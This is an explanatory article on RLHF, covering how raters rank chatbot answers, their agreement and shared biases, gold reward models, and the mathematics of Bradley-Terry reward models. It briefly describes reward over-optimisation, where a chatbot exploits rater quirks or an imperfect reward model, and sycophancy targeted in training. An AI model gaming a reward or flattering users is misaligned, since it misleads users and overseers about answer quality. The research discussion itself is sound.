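# How human rankings train chatbots, and whether simpler methods can replace Bradley-Terry reward models

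## What does it mean to train a chatbot on human rankings?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. In the form that became widely known with ChatGPT, people rank several answers to the same prompt. A second model learns to score answers in a way that predicts these rankings, and developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. In reinforcement learning generally, a system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned higher rewards. In RLHF, a statistical model estimates the reward from human choices, so nobody has to write a rule for it. This is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Whether chatbot training needs this model is open to argument.

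### What a language model does, and what imitation adds

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. To write an answer, software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer ends. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole answer. If x is the prompt and the answer y consists of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, then

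π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

For any prompt, the chatbot defines a probability distribution over answers. In reinforcement learning, the system being trained is called the policy, which is why it is written π. Here the policy is the chatbot, viewed as that distribution. Training moves probability from some answers to others.

Developers begin by training the model to predict a large amount of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model continues text well but answers questions badly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, gives two models the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only this first training, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B,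 which has also had RLHF and related training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, and stops. The base model rambles because it was trained to predict text such as web pages, which do ramble like that, rather than to help the person who typed the question.

Supervised fine-tuning closes part of the gap by teaching the model the question-and-answer format. People write example answers, and developers train the model further to imitate them, raising the probability of each token in the example given the tokens before it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

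A model trained to imitate example answers doesn't learn which answers are better. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that imitation makes no distinction between inventing a fact and choosing the wrong synonym, since both are departures from the example text. Imitation also pulls the model towards every example, including weak ones. Even if the examples were better, each would show only one answer and carry no information about any other. If the fine-tuned model produces two fluent answers that appear in none of the examples, their probabilities measure how typical each one is of the text the model has seen, and a popular mistake can easily be more typical than the truth.

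Stiennon and colleagues came close to testing whether a bigger model could make up for this, using summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a model trained on human comparisons to the original human-written ones 61% of the time. A model with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) but only supervised training was preferred to the originals 43% of the time. The models trained on comparisons also wrote longer summaries, and among the largest models tested, length accounted for about a third of their advantage.

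### Why ask people to compare

If examples can't show what is better, a chatbot can learn from people's judgement instead, because people can often recognise good work that they could neither define nor produce. The alternative is to write a formula for "better" that a program can compute, but this can be hard to do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot learning to scramble an egg. It isn't clear what formula over the robot's sensor readings would represent a well-scrambled egg, and a rough formula tends to produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what people want. A good answer to a question is surely no easier to define.

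The most direct way to use human judgment would be to have a person score every answer the chatbot writes during training. Christiano and colleagues called this prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

Scoring a chatbot's answers with a fitted model saves little human labour in a single training run, and may save none. Each InstructGPT run involved 256,000 freshly written answers, while the raters had ranked between 130,000 and 300,000 to train the model, at four to nine answers for each of some 33,000 prompts. Timing is also a problem for human scoring, because the answers don't exist until the chatbot writes them. InstructGPT wrote them in batches of 512 and was updated after each batch, so people would have had to finish scoring one batch before the next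 could start, some 500 times in a row. A fitted model scores each batch immediately, and Ouyang and colleagues reused a single one for chatbots of three different sizes without asking the raters for anything more.

Developers can ask people to rate answers or to compare them. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give "in some domains" and equally useful for learning what they prefer. This is a modest claim, and some people still defend ratings.

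### One prompt and three answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why it is warmer in summer than in winter. Sampled three times, the chatbot produces these:

- Answer A: "The Earth's axis leans. In June the northern half leans towards the sun, so sunlight falls on it more steeply and for more hours a day. In December it leans away."
- Answer B: "The Earth follows an oval path around the sun. In summer that path brings us closest to the sun, so far more heat reaches the ground. By winter we have swung out to the distant end, which explains the short, cold days."
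- Answer C: "Because of the Earth's tilt."

A is right. C is right but very incomplete. B reads smoothly but is false, because the Earth is closest to the sun in early January, during the northern winter.

The pipeline handles them as follows.

1. Developers sample several answers to each of many prompts from the current chatbot. A, B and C are one such set.
2. A rater reads the set and orders it, say A first, then B, then C. The ordering contains three preference pairs, each made up of two answers and a label for the winner: A over B, A over C, B over C. Nothing in it records by how much A won.
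3. Developers fit a reward model to the pairs. This is a model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, its score, meant to predict human preference. The usual way to build one is to take a language model and replace its final layer, the one that produces token probabilities, with a layer that outputs one number.
4. The chatbot writes new answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the answers with higher scores. No person reads anything at this stage. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from where it started.
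5. Developers sample answers from the retrained chatbot, send them to raters, and go round again.

In practice, the last step is less regular than this description suggests. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons used responses from chatbots that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, and Stiennon and colleagues changed their procedure along the way rather than repeating a fixed loop.

### What is good, what raters choose, what the model predicts

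"The better answer" can mean at least three different things, and the seasons example can show how all three differ.

The answers can be ranked in three ways. The first is by how good they are, which gives the order A, C, B, assuming a true answer with little detail is better than a well-written false one. The second is by what raters choose. The rater in the example recognised A as the best but put B above C, perhaps because B looks more like an explanation. The third is by what the reward model predicts raters would choose. It was trained on thousands of other comparisons, and if longer answers won most of them, it may well score B above A, giving the order B, A, C. The chatbot trains on this third ranking and has no access to the other two.

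*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) also separates the mismatch between the reward model and the labels from the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. More comparisons or a larger reward model can reduce the first by bringing the predictions closer to the raters' choices. Ouyang and colleagues measured it by testing their reward models on groups of raters whose choices they had left out of the fitting, and the models picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time. No such measurement exists for the distance between the raters and the truth, and more labels of the same kind won't reduce it. If most raters believe that summer comes from being nearer the sun, a reward model that predicts their choices more accurately will favour B more reliably.

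This can happen even when raters are careful. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which hired raters liked summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor, because the two groups had different ideas of quality. Rankings also depend on the instructions raters receive. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when collecting the InstructGPT training data, but to do the reverse in the final evaluation. The same careful rater could prefer B to C under the first instruction and reverse that ranking under the second.

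### What "gold" means

People sometimes overstate the reliability of human rankings by calling them a gold standard, meaning a measurement that everyone agrees to treat as the truth when checking others. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that overall preference scores capture many kinds of error but under-represent factual ones, and that people prefer answers with a more assertive tone. Assertiveness also skews their judgement of whether an answer contains errors. Answer B, a fluent wrong answer that beats a correct one, is an example of a fault that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as common in preference data.

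Some critics doubt that the recorded choices are always preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an opinion on the spot because they were asked for one. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that the inconsistency was skewed in particular directions, so hiring more similar raters would not necessarily average it out. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes experiments in which raters failed to notice that their recorded preferences had been swapped.

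Rankings also depend on who does the ranking. About 40 contractors labelled the InstructGPT data, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to a specific group of people, not to "human values" in general. The rankings are still evidence about quality, as judged by particular people working under particular instructions.

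In research papers, "gold" also has a narrower sense that is easy to confuse with the first. Gao and colleagues studied what happens to true quality when a chatbot trains hard against an imperfect reward model. Measuring true quality with people would have taken a huge number of labels, so they used the scores of an existing reward model, the 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, as the truth. They called this the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always in favour of the answer it scored higher, and Gao and colleagues used those labels to train smaller reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised chatbot answers against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising, an effect known as over-optimisation.

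Such an experiment treats the gold reward model's scores as the truth. This lets researchers observe the first mismatch, between reward model and labels, without paying for human labels. It cannot show the second, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. If the InstructGPT raters had liked answers like B, the gold reward model would probably have learned that preference, and B would have counted as good in the experiment. Researchers still use this method. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label data for reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion.

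### Where the method came from

Modern RLHF began with Atari games and simulated robots rather than language. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries, using about 65,000 comparisons, and in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended it to user requests in general. Their raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but no such training. ChatGPT made the method famous soon afterwards. Lambert now describes it as one part of a longer training sequence that also includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check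 the answer.

All three projects used the Bradley-Terry model to turn comparisons into scores. Raters can rank A, B and C without it. The algorithm that retrains the chatbot requires a score for each answer, but it would run just as well on scores produced another way. The remaining question is whether turning comparisons into scores requires the Bradley-Terry model.

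## How are the rankings collected, and how far do raters agree?

Most people who rank chatbot answers are paid to do it, and someone else usually wrote the prompt. They have to work out what that person wanted, read the answers, and check facts where they can. They then enter a judgement in whatever form the developer's software provides, and the reward model learns only from those entries.

### The raters and their instructions

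Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked some answers. The researchers chose raters partly by how closely their flags and rankings matched the researchers' own, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. Among the 19 raters who later filled in a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each.

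Later projects recruited more people and more specialists. *HelpSteer* (2023), the first in a series of public datasets from the chip company Nvidia, used about 200 people in the United States, who took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions, experience as a software engineer for code, and fluency in the language for non-English prompts. Pay can be modest. A rater who spoke to Nieman Lab earned $17 to $20 an hour on most projects, working in half-hour blocks.

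Instructions to raters matter most when the answers have different strengths. For borderline cases in the final InstructGPT evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave stricter instructions in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Their raters had to put following the prompt's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order, and search the internet when unsure of a fact. If one answer was correct and the other wasn't, raters had to call the correct one "much better", the strongest rating available. The rater in the earlier example preferred B, the fluent but false answer about the seasons, to C, the terse but true one. Under this rule, C would be rated "much better" than B, provided the rater looked up the Earth's orbit and saw that B was false.

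### Five ways to record a judgement

The same opinion about the seasons answers leaves a different record in each of the common formats.

| Format | A possible record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | B over C | By how much |
| Ranking of several | A, then B, then C | Whether A won narrowly or easily |
| Strength of preference | B slightly better than C | Whether either answer is any good |
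| Rating of single answers, 1 to 7 | A 6, B 5, C 5 | Which of B and C is better |
| Thumbs up or down | B up | How B compares with anything else |

Developers often collect both ratings and rankings. InstructGPT raters scored every answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, before ranking the whole set. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on the comparisons and keep the ratings as supplementary information.

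Scales for strength of preference differ mainly in whether they allow a tie. HelpSteer2-Preference used six steps, from one answer being much better to the other being much better, with no middle option. Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage raters from staying neutral, though raters could still reject both answers as invalid. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties between answers of similar quality. The difference matters less than it seems, because both reward models learned only from pairs that people could tell apart. Ouyang and colleagues dropped the ties before training, and HelpSteer2-Preference dropped pairs on which the raters' judgements roughly cancelled out.

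The recorded strength of a preference may also depend on who manages the raters. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters from Scale AI most often chose the middle strength, "better", for one answer or the other. Raters from a second supplier, Translated, handled the prompts in other languages, and their judgements clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the suppliers may have trained their raters differently, or that the prompts in other languages were easier and the answers closer in quality. If training explains the difference, "much better" doesn't mean the same thing from both suppliers.

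Ratings of single answers are coarse. On the 0-to-4 helpfulness scale in *HelpSteer2* (2024), a 3 means mostly helpful with some room for improvement, which describes a great many answers. HelpSteer2-Preference added comparisons of the same answers and found that in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, raters still showed a consistent preference for one answer. But a comparison can't show that both answers are bad. Lambert points out that the winning answer is often only the better of those on offer, and may itself be wrong.

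### From one ranking to many pairs

The InstructGPT rankings, of four to nine answers each, contain more pairs than answers. With K answers, each can be set against K − 1 others. Multiplying K by K − 1 counts every pair twice, once from each side, so the number of pairs is

K(K − 1)/2

Ranking four answers gives 4 × 3/2 = 6 pairs, and ranking nine gives 9 × 8/2 = 36. A rater who ranks nine answers instead of four reads a little over twice as much and produces six times as many pairs. The 33,000 InstructGPT prompts would yield between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs, including ties.

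The 36 pairs carry less information than 36 separate judgements, because many follow from others. Once a rater has put A above B and B above C, the pair A over C adds nothing. Nine answers can be ordered in 9! = 362,880 ways, while 36 independent choices have 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, possible outcomes. A ranking of nine therefore holds at most about 18.5 bits, roughly half the 36 bits that independent pairs could hold, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A rater who misreads one of the nine answers can also spoil all eight pairs that contain it.

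When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, this overlap made the reward model overfit in a single pass through the data, meaning that it fitted the training answers too closely and did worse on new ones. Software trains a reward model in batches. It measures the model's error on a group of examples, adjusts the parameters slightly and moves on to the next group. Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so after shuffling, the same answer could affect eight separate adjustments. This had much the same effect as going through the data more than once, which already tended to make their models overfit.

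The solution was to keep all the pairs from one ranking in the same batch and average the error over them. Each ranking then contributed to only one adjustment of the model, and a ranking with 36 pairs counted no more than one with six. Accuracy on held-back comparisons improved considerably. Training also took less computation, because the model could score each of the nine answers once and reuse the scores in every pair.

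### How far raters agree

The raters who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time. A second group of raters, who had not been screened and contributed no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Screening evidently did not cause the agreement, although the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

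Agreement depends heavily on which answers people compare. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, the researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest. When they had discussed the comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time. This suggests that much disagreement arises because one reader notices something another misses, though people may also just give way when they talk a choice over. Some disagreement reflects real differences in values, which need separate treatment.

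More recent datasets report what look like much higher figures. Wang and colleagues measured agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement scores 1 and random answering scores 0. The score is weighted so that when two raters favour opposite responses, the disagreement counts far more if both say "much better" than if both say "slightly better". The published preferences score 0.878, which is high. The raw judgements scored 0.489, which means the weighted disagreement between raters was about half what chance would produce.

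Most of the improvement came from filtering. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three judgements closest to one another and removed the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For instance, if the judgements were −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three were −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair was removed. They then averaged the three judgements and removed any pair whose average rounded to zero. This rule can remove a pair even when two of the three raters prefer the same answer, since −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33. The two rules together removed about three pairs in ten.

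HelpSteer3-Preference, which filters outlying judgements in a similar way, reports 0.890. These high values cover only the judgements kept after filtering, so they are poor evidence that people now agree more about chatbot answers. Ignoring ties, 72.6% agreement in InstructGPT corresponds to an unweighted kappa of (0.726 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.45, close to the raw 0.489 in HelpSteer2-Preference. The HelpSteer2-Preference figure is a weighted kappa, so the two aren't the same measure, but there is no sign here of a large change in agreement between 2022 and 2024.

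### What agreement implies about a reward model's accuracy

A model can agree with raters more than 72.6% of the time, the rate at which raters agree with each other, because it can learn to pick the answer that most of them prefer. Suppose a share p of raters prefers the more popular of two answers. Two raters picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A model that always picks the more popular answer agrees with a random rater with probability p, which is at least as high and usually higher.

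How far a model's best possible accuracy can exceed the agreement rate depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. If opinion splits in the same proportion on every pair, 72.6% agreement requires a split of 83.6% to 16.4%, since 0.836² + 0.164² ≈ 0.726. The best possible model would then predict individual choices 84% of the time. If raters are instead unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, agreement is again about 72.6%, but the best possible accuracy is no higher, because no model can do better than guess on the divided pairs.

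InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by raters whose other judgements they had trained on. Depending on how the raters' disagreements were spread across comparisons, that was either close to the best possible accuracy or more than ten points below it, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

In the summarisation project, raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. If opinion split in the same proportion on every pair, and the researchers judged like any other rater, the majority should reach about 78%. If pairs were either unanimous or evenly divided, it should stay at 72%, because on an evenly divided pair the majority is no more likely than a single rater to match the researchers. The observed 77% is close to the 78% expected from a uniform split, which suggests that a reward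 model for those summaries could do noticeably better than the agreement rate. This is a rough guide, because the project's easy and hard comparisons show that the split wasn't uniform.

Testing a reward model only on pairs that raters agreed about can also raise its measured accuracy without improving the model. The 352 pairs that Wang and colleagues held back for testing had all passed their filter, so accuracy on them isn't comparable with accuracy on InstructGPT's unfiltered choices.

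### Biases that raters share

When most raters share a bias, they agree more, so high agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a related problem. If the same people train a chatbot and then evaluate it, good results show that it satisfies those people, quirks included, and training rewards it for exploiting those quirks.

Length is the easiest bias to measure. Longer summaries can be better because they contain more, so the part of the summarisation models' advantage that came from length isn't all error. Under the HelpSteer guidelines, by contrast, raters should slightly prefer the shorter of two answers that seem tied. Raters who follow this rule will agree with each other even on pairs where none of them has a preference.

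*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that a confident tone skews people's judgement of errors, but raters seldom give tone as a reason for their choices. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had people explain their choices and used a language model to classify the explanations. About 0.3% mentioned how authoritative or assertive an answer was, and a similar share mentioned whether it agreed with beliefs the user had stated.

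Wang and colleagues take the low figures as a sign that their guidelines kept raters focused on substance. This may be partly right, but raters' explanations are weak evidence for it, because someone who trusts an answer for sounding confident will probably write that it was accurate. Wang and colleagues took their list of such factors from earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, which found that these factors substantially influence human judgement.

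How much raters reward an answer for agreeing with the user also depends on who the raters are. Users who give a thumbs up to an answer in their own chat may be rewarding it for taking their side, whereas a contractor reading a stranger's conversation has no opinion of their own at stake. For this reason, Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers.

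The order in which raters see the answers may also matter. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because the answer people read last made a stronger impression or because stronger models happened to write more of the second answers. HelpSteer3-Preference showed no overall lean toward either position, with an average judgement of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3.

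### Project Lily

A leak in September 2026 gave some idea of how OpenAI now does this work. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and critique the chatbot's replies. Internal documents show them training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree with users) and to stop presenting itself as human. Anthropic, which develops the rival chatbot Claude, confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

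According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a contractor first summarises what the user was trying to do, then critiques several versions of the response and scores each from 1 to 7. Writing the summary first makes the rater settle on an interpretation of the prompt. InstructGPT's raters also used a seven-point scale. Scores for several answers to one prompt can still be turned into pairwise comparisons. For example, scores of 6, 5, 5 and 2 give five preferences and one tie.

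It may be safer to use such marks to compare answers in pairs. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* describes work that reportedly pays over $50 an hour, and one reviewer said that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. If the guidelines become stricter in March, a 5 from February and a 5 from April mean different things. The order of four answers that one person marked in one sitting should be less affected by such changes.

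Tom's Hardware also reports that Project Lily flags obvious mistakes but doesn't otherwise grade factual accuracy, and infers that other teams probably grade it. A Project Lily reviewer might well give answer B a good mark, since its claim about the Earth's orbit is plausible, polite and free of flattery.

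## How does the Bradley-Terry model turn comparisons into scores?

A single comparison shows which response won but not by how much. The Bradley-Terry model infers the margin from how often each response wins. If nearly everyone prefers response A to response B, A should score far above B, and if people are evenly split, the two scores should be equal.

### Two ways to write the same model

The model gives each item i a positive number p_i, its strength, and assumes that

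P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that one item beats another is its strength divided by the sum of their two strengths. An item of strength 3 therefore has a three in four chance of beating an item of strength 1. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed this formula in 1929 for rating the players in a tournament. Bradley and Terry published the same formula in 1952, in a paper on paired comparisons.

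Reward models use a second form. Let r_i be the natural logarithm of p_i, so that p_i = e^(r_i). Strengths must be positive, whereas r_i can be any number, which suits the output of a neural network. Substituting e^(r_i) and e^(r_j) into the formula and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 5 gives 99.3%. Conversely, if i wins with probability P, the gap is ln(P/(1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula in different units. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so one unit of r equals about 174 Elo points.

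### Scores for the three seasons answers

Suppose 100 raters compare A, the full and correct answer about the seasons, with B, the fluent but false one, and 73 prefer A. The odds are 73 to 27, so the gap between the two scores is ln(73/27), or about 1. If B beats C, the terse but true answer, by the same 73 votes to 27, the gap between B and C is also about 1.

Nobody has compared A with C yet, but score gaps add up, so under the model A should lead C by about 2 and win 88% of the time. A is 2.7 times as strong as B, and B is 2.7 times as strong as C, so A is 7.3 times as strong as C. If C's score is set to 0, B scores 1 and A scores 2. B scores above C, despite B's mistake about the Earth's orbit, because more people picked it.

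Asking another 100 raters to choose between A and C would test the 88% figure. Because all three sets of votes are subject to chance, about 75 to 95 votes for A would be consistent with the model. If A got only 60, the three results would be hard to fit on one scale. If most raters preferred C to A, the answers would form a cycle, and no set of scores could place the winner above the loser in all three comparisons.

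Scores can rarely match all the votes exactly, so the fitted scores are usually a compromise. Suppose 80 of the 100 raters prefer A to C. The standard method, maximum likelihood, finds the scores under which the recorded votes are most probable. Here it sets the gaps from A to B and from B to C at 0.82 each. Those gaps imply vote shares of 69% for A over B, 69% for B over C and 84% for A over C, against the recorded 73%, 73% and 80%. None of these shares matches exactly, but the predicted total for each answer matches the votes it received. For example, A won 73 + 80 = 153 votes, and the fitted scores predict about 69 + 84 = 153. Zermelo showed that a set of results like this has only one best-fitting set of strengths, apart from multiplying them all by the same number.

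### Why the curve is logistic

Many other S-shaped curves would turn gaps into probabilities, and the usual justification for choosing this one starts from noisy judgement. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) assumes that every answer has a fixed true value, r. Each rater perceives that value with a personal bias added, and picks whichever answer then looks better. Each rater's choice is fully determined, and the outcome is random only because nobody knows in advance which rater will do the comparing.

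Let ε_A and ε_B be the biases that a randomly chosen rater adds to r_A and r_B. The rater picks A if r_A + ε_A is greater than r_B + ε_B, so the chance that A wins is the probability that ε_B − ε_A is less than the gap r_A − r_B. How this probability changes with the gap depends entirely on how the biases are distributed.

The logistic curve follows if each error has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The probability that a Gumbel error is at most t is exp(−e^(−t)). Write Δ for the gap r_A − r_B, and suppose the error on A happens to equal t. A then wins if the error on B is below t + Δ, which has probability exp(−e^(−t) × e^(−Δ)). Averaging over all possible values of t, weighted by how likely each one is, gives

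P(A beats B) = ∫ e^(−t) × exp(−e^(−t)) × exp(−e^(−t) × e^(−Δ)) dt

Substituting u = e^(−t) turns this into the integral of exp(−u(1 + e^(−Δ))) for u from 0 to infinity, which is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), the Bradley-Terry formula.

It would be quicker to assume only that the difference between two errors is logistic, without specifying the distribution of the individual errors. With three answers, A, B and C, this assumption can hold for every pair at once, because Gumbel errors on the individual answers make all three differences logistic. The error difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. The sum of two independent logistic quantities isn't logistic, but Sun and colleagues point out that these two differences aren't independent, since both include the error on B.

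If the errors follow the ordinary bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, the result is the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. With s as the standard deviation of each error,

P(A beats B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / (s√2))

where Φ is the probability that a standard Gaussian quantity falls below the given value. Thurstone's model fits the 73% results just as well and predicts that A beats C 89% of the time instead of 88%. Telling these apart would take thousands of raters. The two models disagree more about lopsided contests. If four steps of 73% separated two answers, the weaker one would win 1.8% of the time under Bradley-Terry and 0.7% of the time under Thurstone. Sun and colleagues attribute the popularity of the logistic version to a better fit to data and easier mathematics, citing work on chess ratings.

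In this derivation, the gap between two scores measures the difference in value relative to the size of raters' errors, so a large gap means that people agree about which answer is better, not necessarily that it is much better. Take two answers that are identical except that one misspells a word. Almost everyone who notices will choose the clean one, so the gap may be 3 or 4, although the clean answer is barely more useful. Two answers that recommend different medical treatments might split raters 60 to 40, a gap of only 0.4, even if one of the treatments is dangerous.

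The derivation also requires raters' errors to have the same typical size for every answer to every prompt. This is doubtful, since raters presumably make larger errors when judging a long proof than when judging a one-line greeting.

### Training a network to produce the scores

A table of fitted scores covers only answers that someone has compared, but a reward model must score new ones. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes the usual design in detail. A language model processes the prompt and the answer, and at the last token it produces a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, that represents the text. An added final layer multiplies each number by a weight and sums the results to give the score.

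Training uses maximum likelihood again. The probability of all the recorded choices is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns something to maximise into a loss, a measure of error to minimise. For one preference pair, the loss is

L = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Some papers write the loss in the equivalent form ln(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)). *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences. Logistic regression is the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

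The logarithm is needed for the scores to reflect the size of a majority. Without it, training would maximise the average probability that the model gives to the recorded choices. With 73 votes for A and 27 for B, this average is 0.73σ(Δ) + 0.27(1 − σ(Δ)), or 0.27 + 0.46σ(Δ), which keeps rising as the gap Δ grows. The best gap would be infinite for any majority, whether 51 to 49 or 99 to 1, so the scores would show only which option won. With the logarithm, the best gap is the one at which σ(Δ) equals 0.73, A's share of the votes.

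To reduce the loss, the software calculates how it changes as the gap changes. Calculus gives a simple answer:

dL/dΔ = −(1 − σ(Δ))

Training therefore widens the gap with a gradient of size 1 − σ(Δ), the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome. The gradient is close to 1 when the model strongly favored the wrong outcome, and it shrinks toward 0 as the model assigns more probability to the right one.

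| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted chance of the recorded choice | Loss | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.13 | 0.881 |
| −0.6 | 0.354 | 1.04 | 0.646 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.31 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.13 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The second row could describe a pair seen early in training. Suppose the reward model scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.0, perhaps because B is longer, but the rater chose A. The gap is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, so the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.354. The loss is −ln 0.354 = 1.04, and the push is 1 − 0.354 = 0.646, upward on A's score and downward on B's. If the software could move each score directly by a tenth of the push, A would rise to 0.465 and B would fall to 0.935. The probability of the rater's choice would then rise from 0.354 to 0.384.

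In a real reward model, the software can change the scores only by changing the network's parameters. The change to the final layer's weights is proportional to 0.646 times the difference between the two hidden states, so anything the hidden states have in common cancels out. A and B are both in English and both about the seasons, so the final layer learns nothing about either property from this pair, but it learns a good deal about whatever distinguishes the two answers.

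Suppose the training data contain all 100 votes on A and B. Each of the 73 votes for A pushes the gap Δ wider by 1 − σ(Δ), and each of the 27 votes for B pushes it narrower by σ(Δ). These pushes balance when 73(1 − σ(Δ)) = 27σ(Δ), so σ(Δ) = 0.73 and the gap is 0.99. The network isn't given the vote totals, and it reaches the right gap only because the data include the votes for both A and B.

When a pair has just one label, training always pushes its two scores further apart. The push weakens as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so repeated training on the same pair widens the gap without limit. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting. Some versions of the loss require a wider gap when the rater recorded a strong preference.

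### Reading a raw score

The loss contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 100 to every seasons answer gives A = 102, B = 101 and C = 100, and leaves each prediction and each training push unchanged. A different constant for each prompt makes no difference either. Zhao proves this by adding an arbitrary amount c(x) to every answer to prompt x:

(r_A + c(x)) − (r_B + c(x)) = r_A − r_B

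A score of zero therefore has no fixed meaning, and a score alone doesn't show whether an answer is good or bad. If a reward model scores a poem at 3 and some tax advice at −1, those scores don't show which is better. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine the overall level of the scores for that prompt. That level depends on the network's starting parameters and on side effects of training on other prompts.

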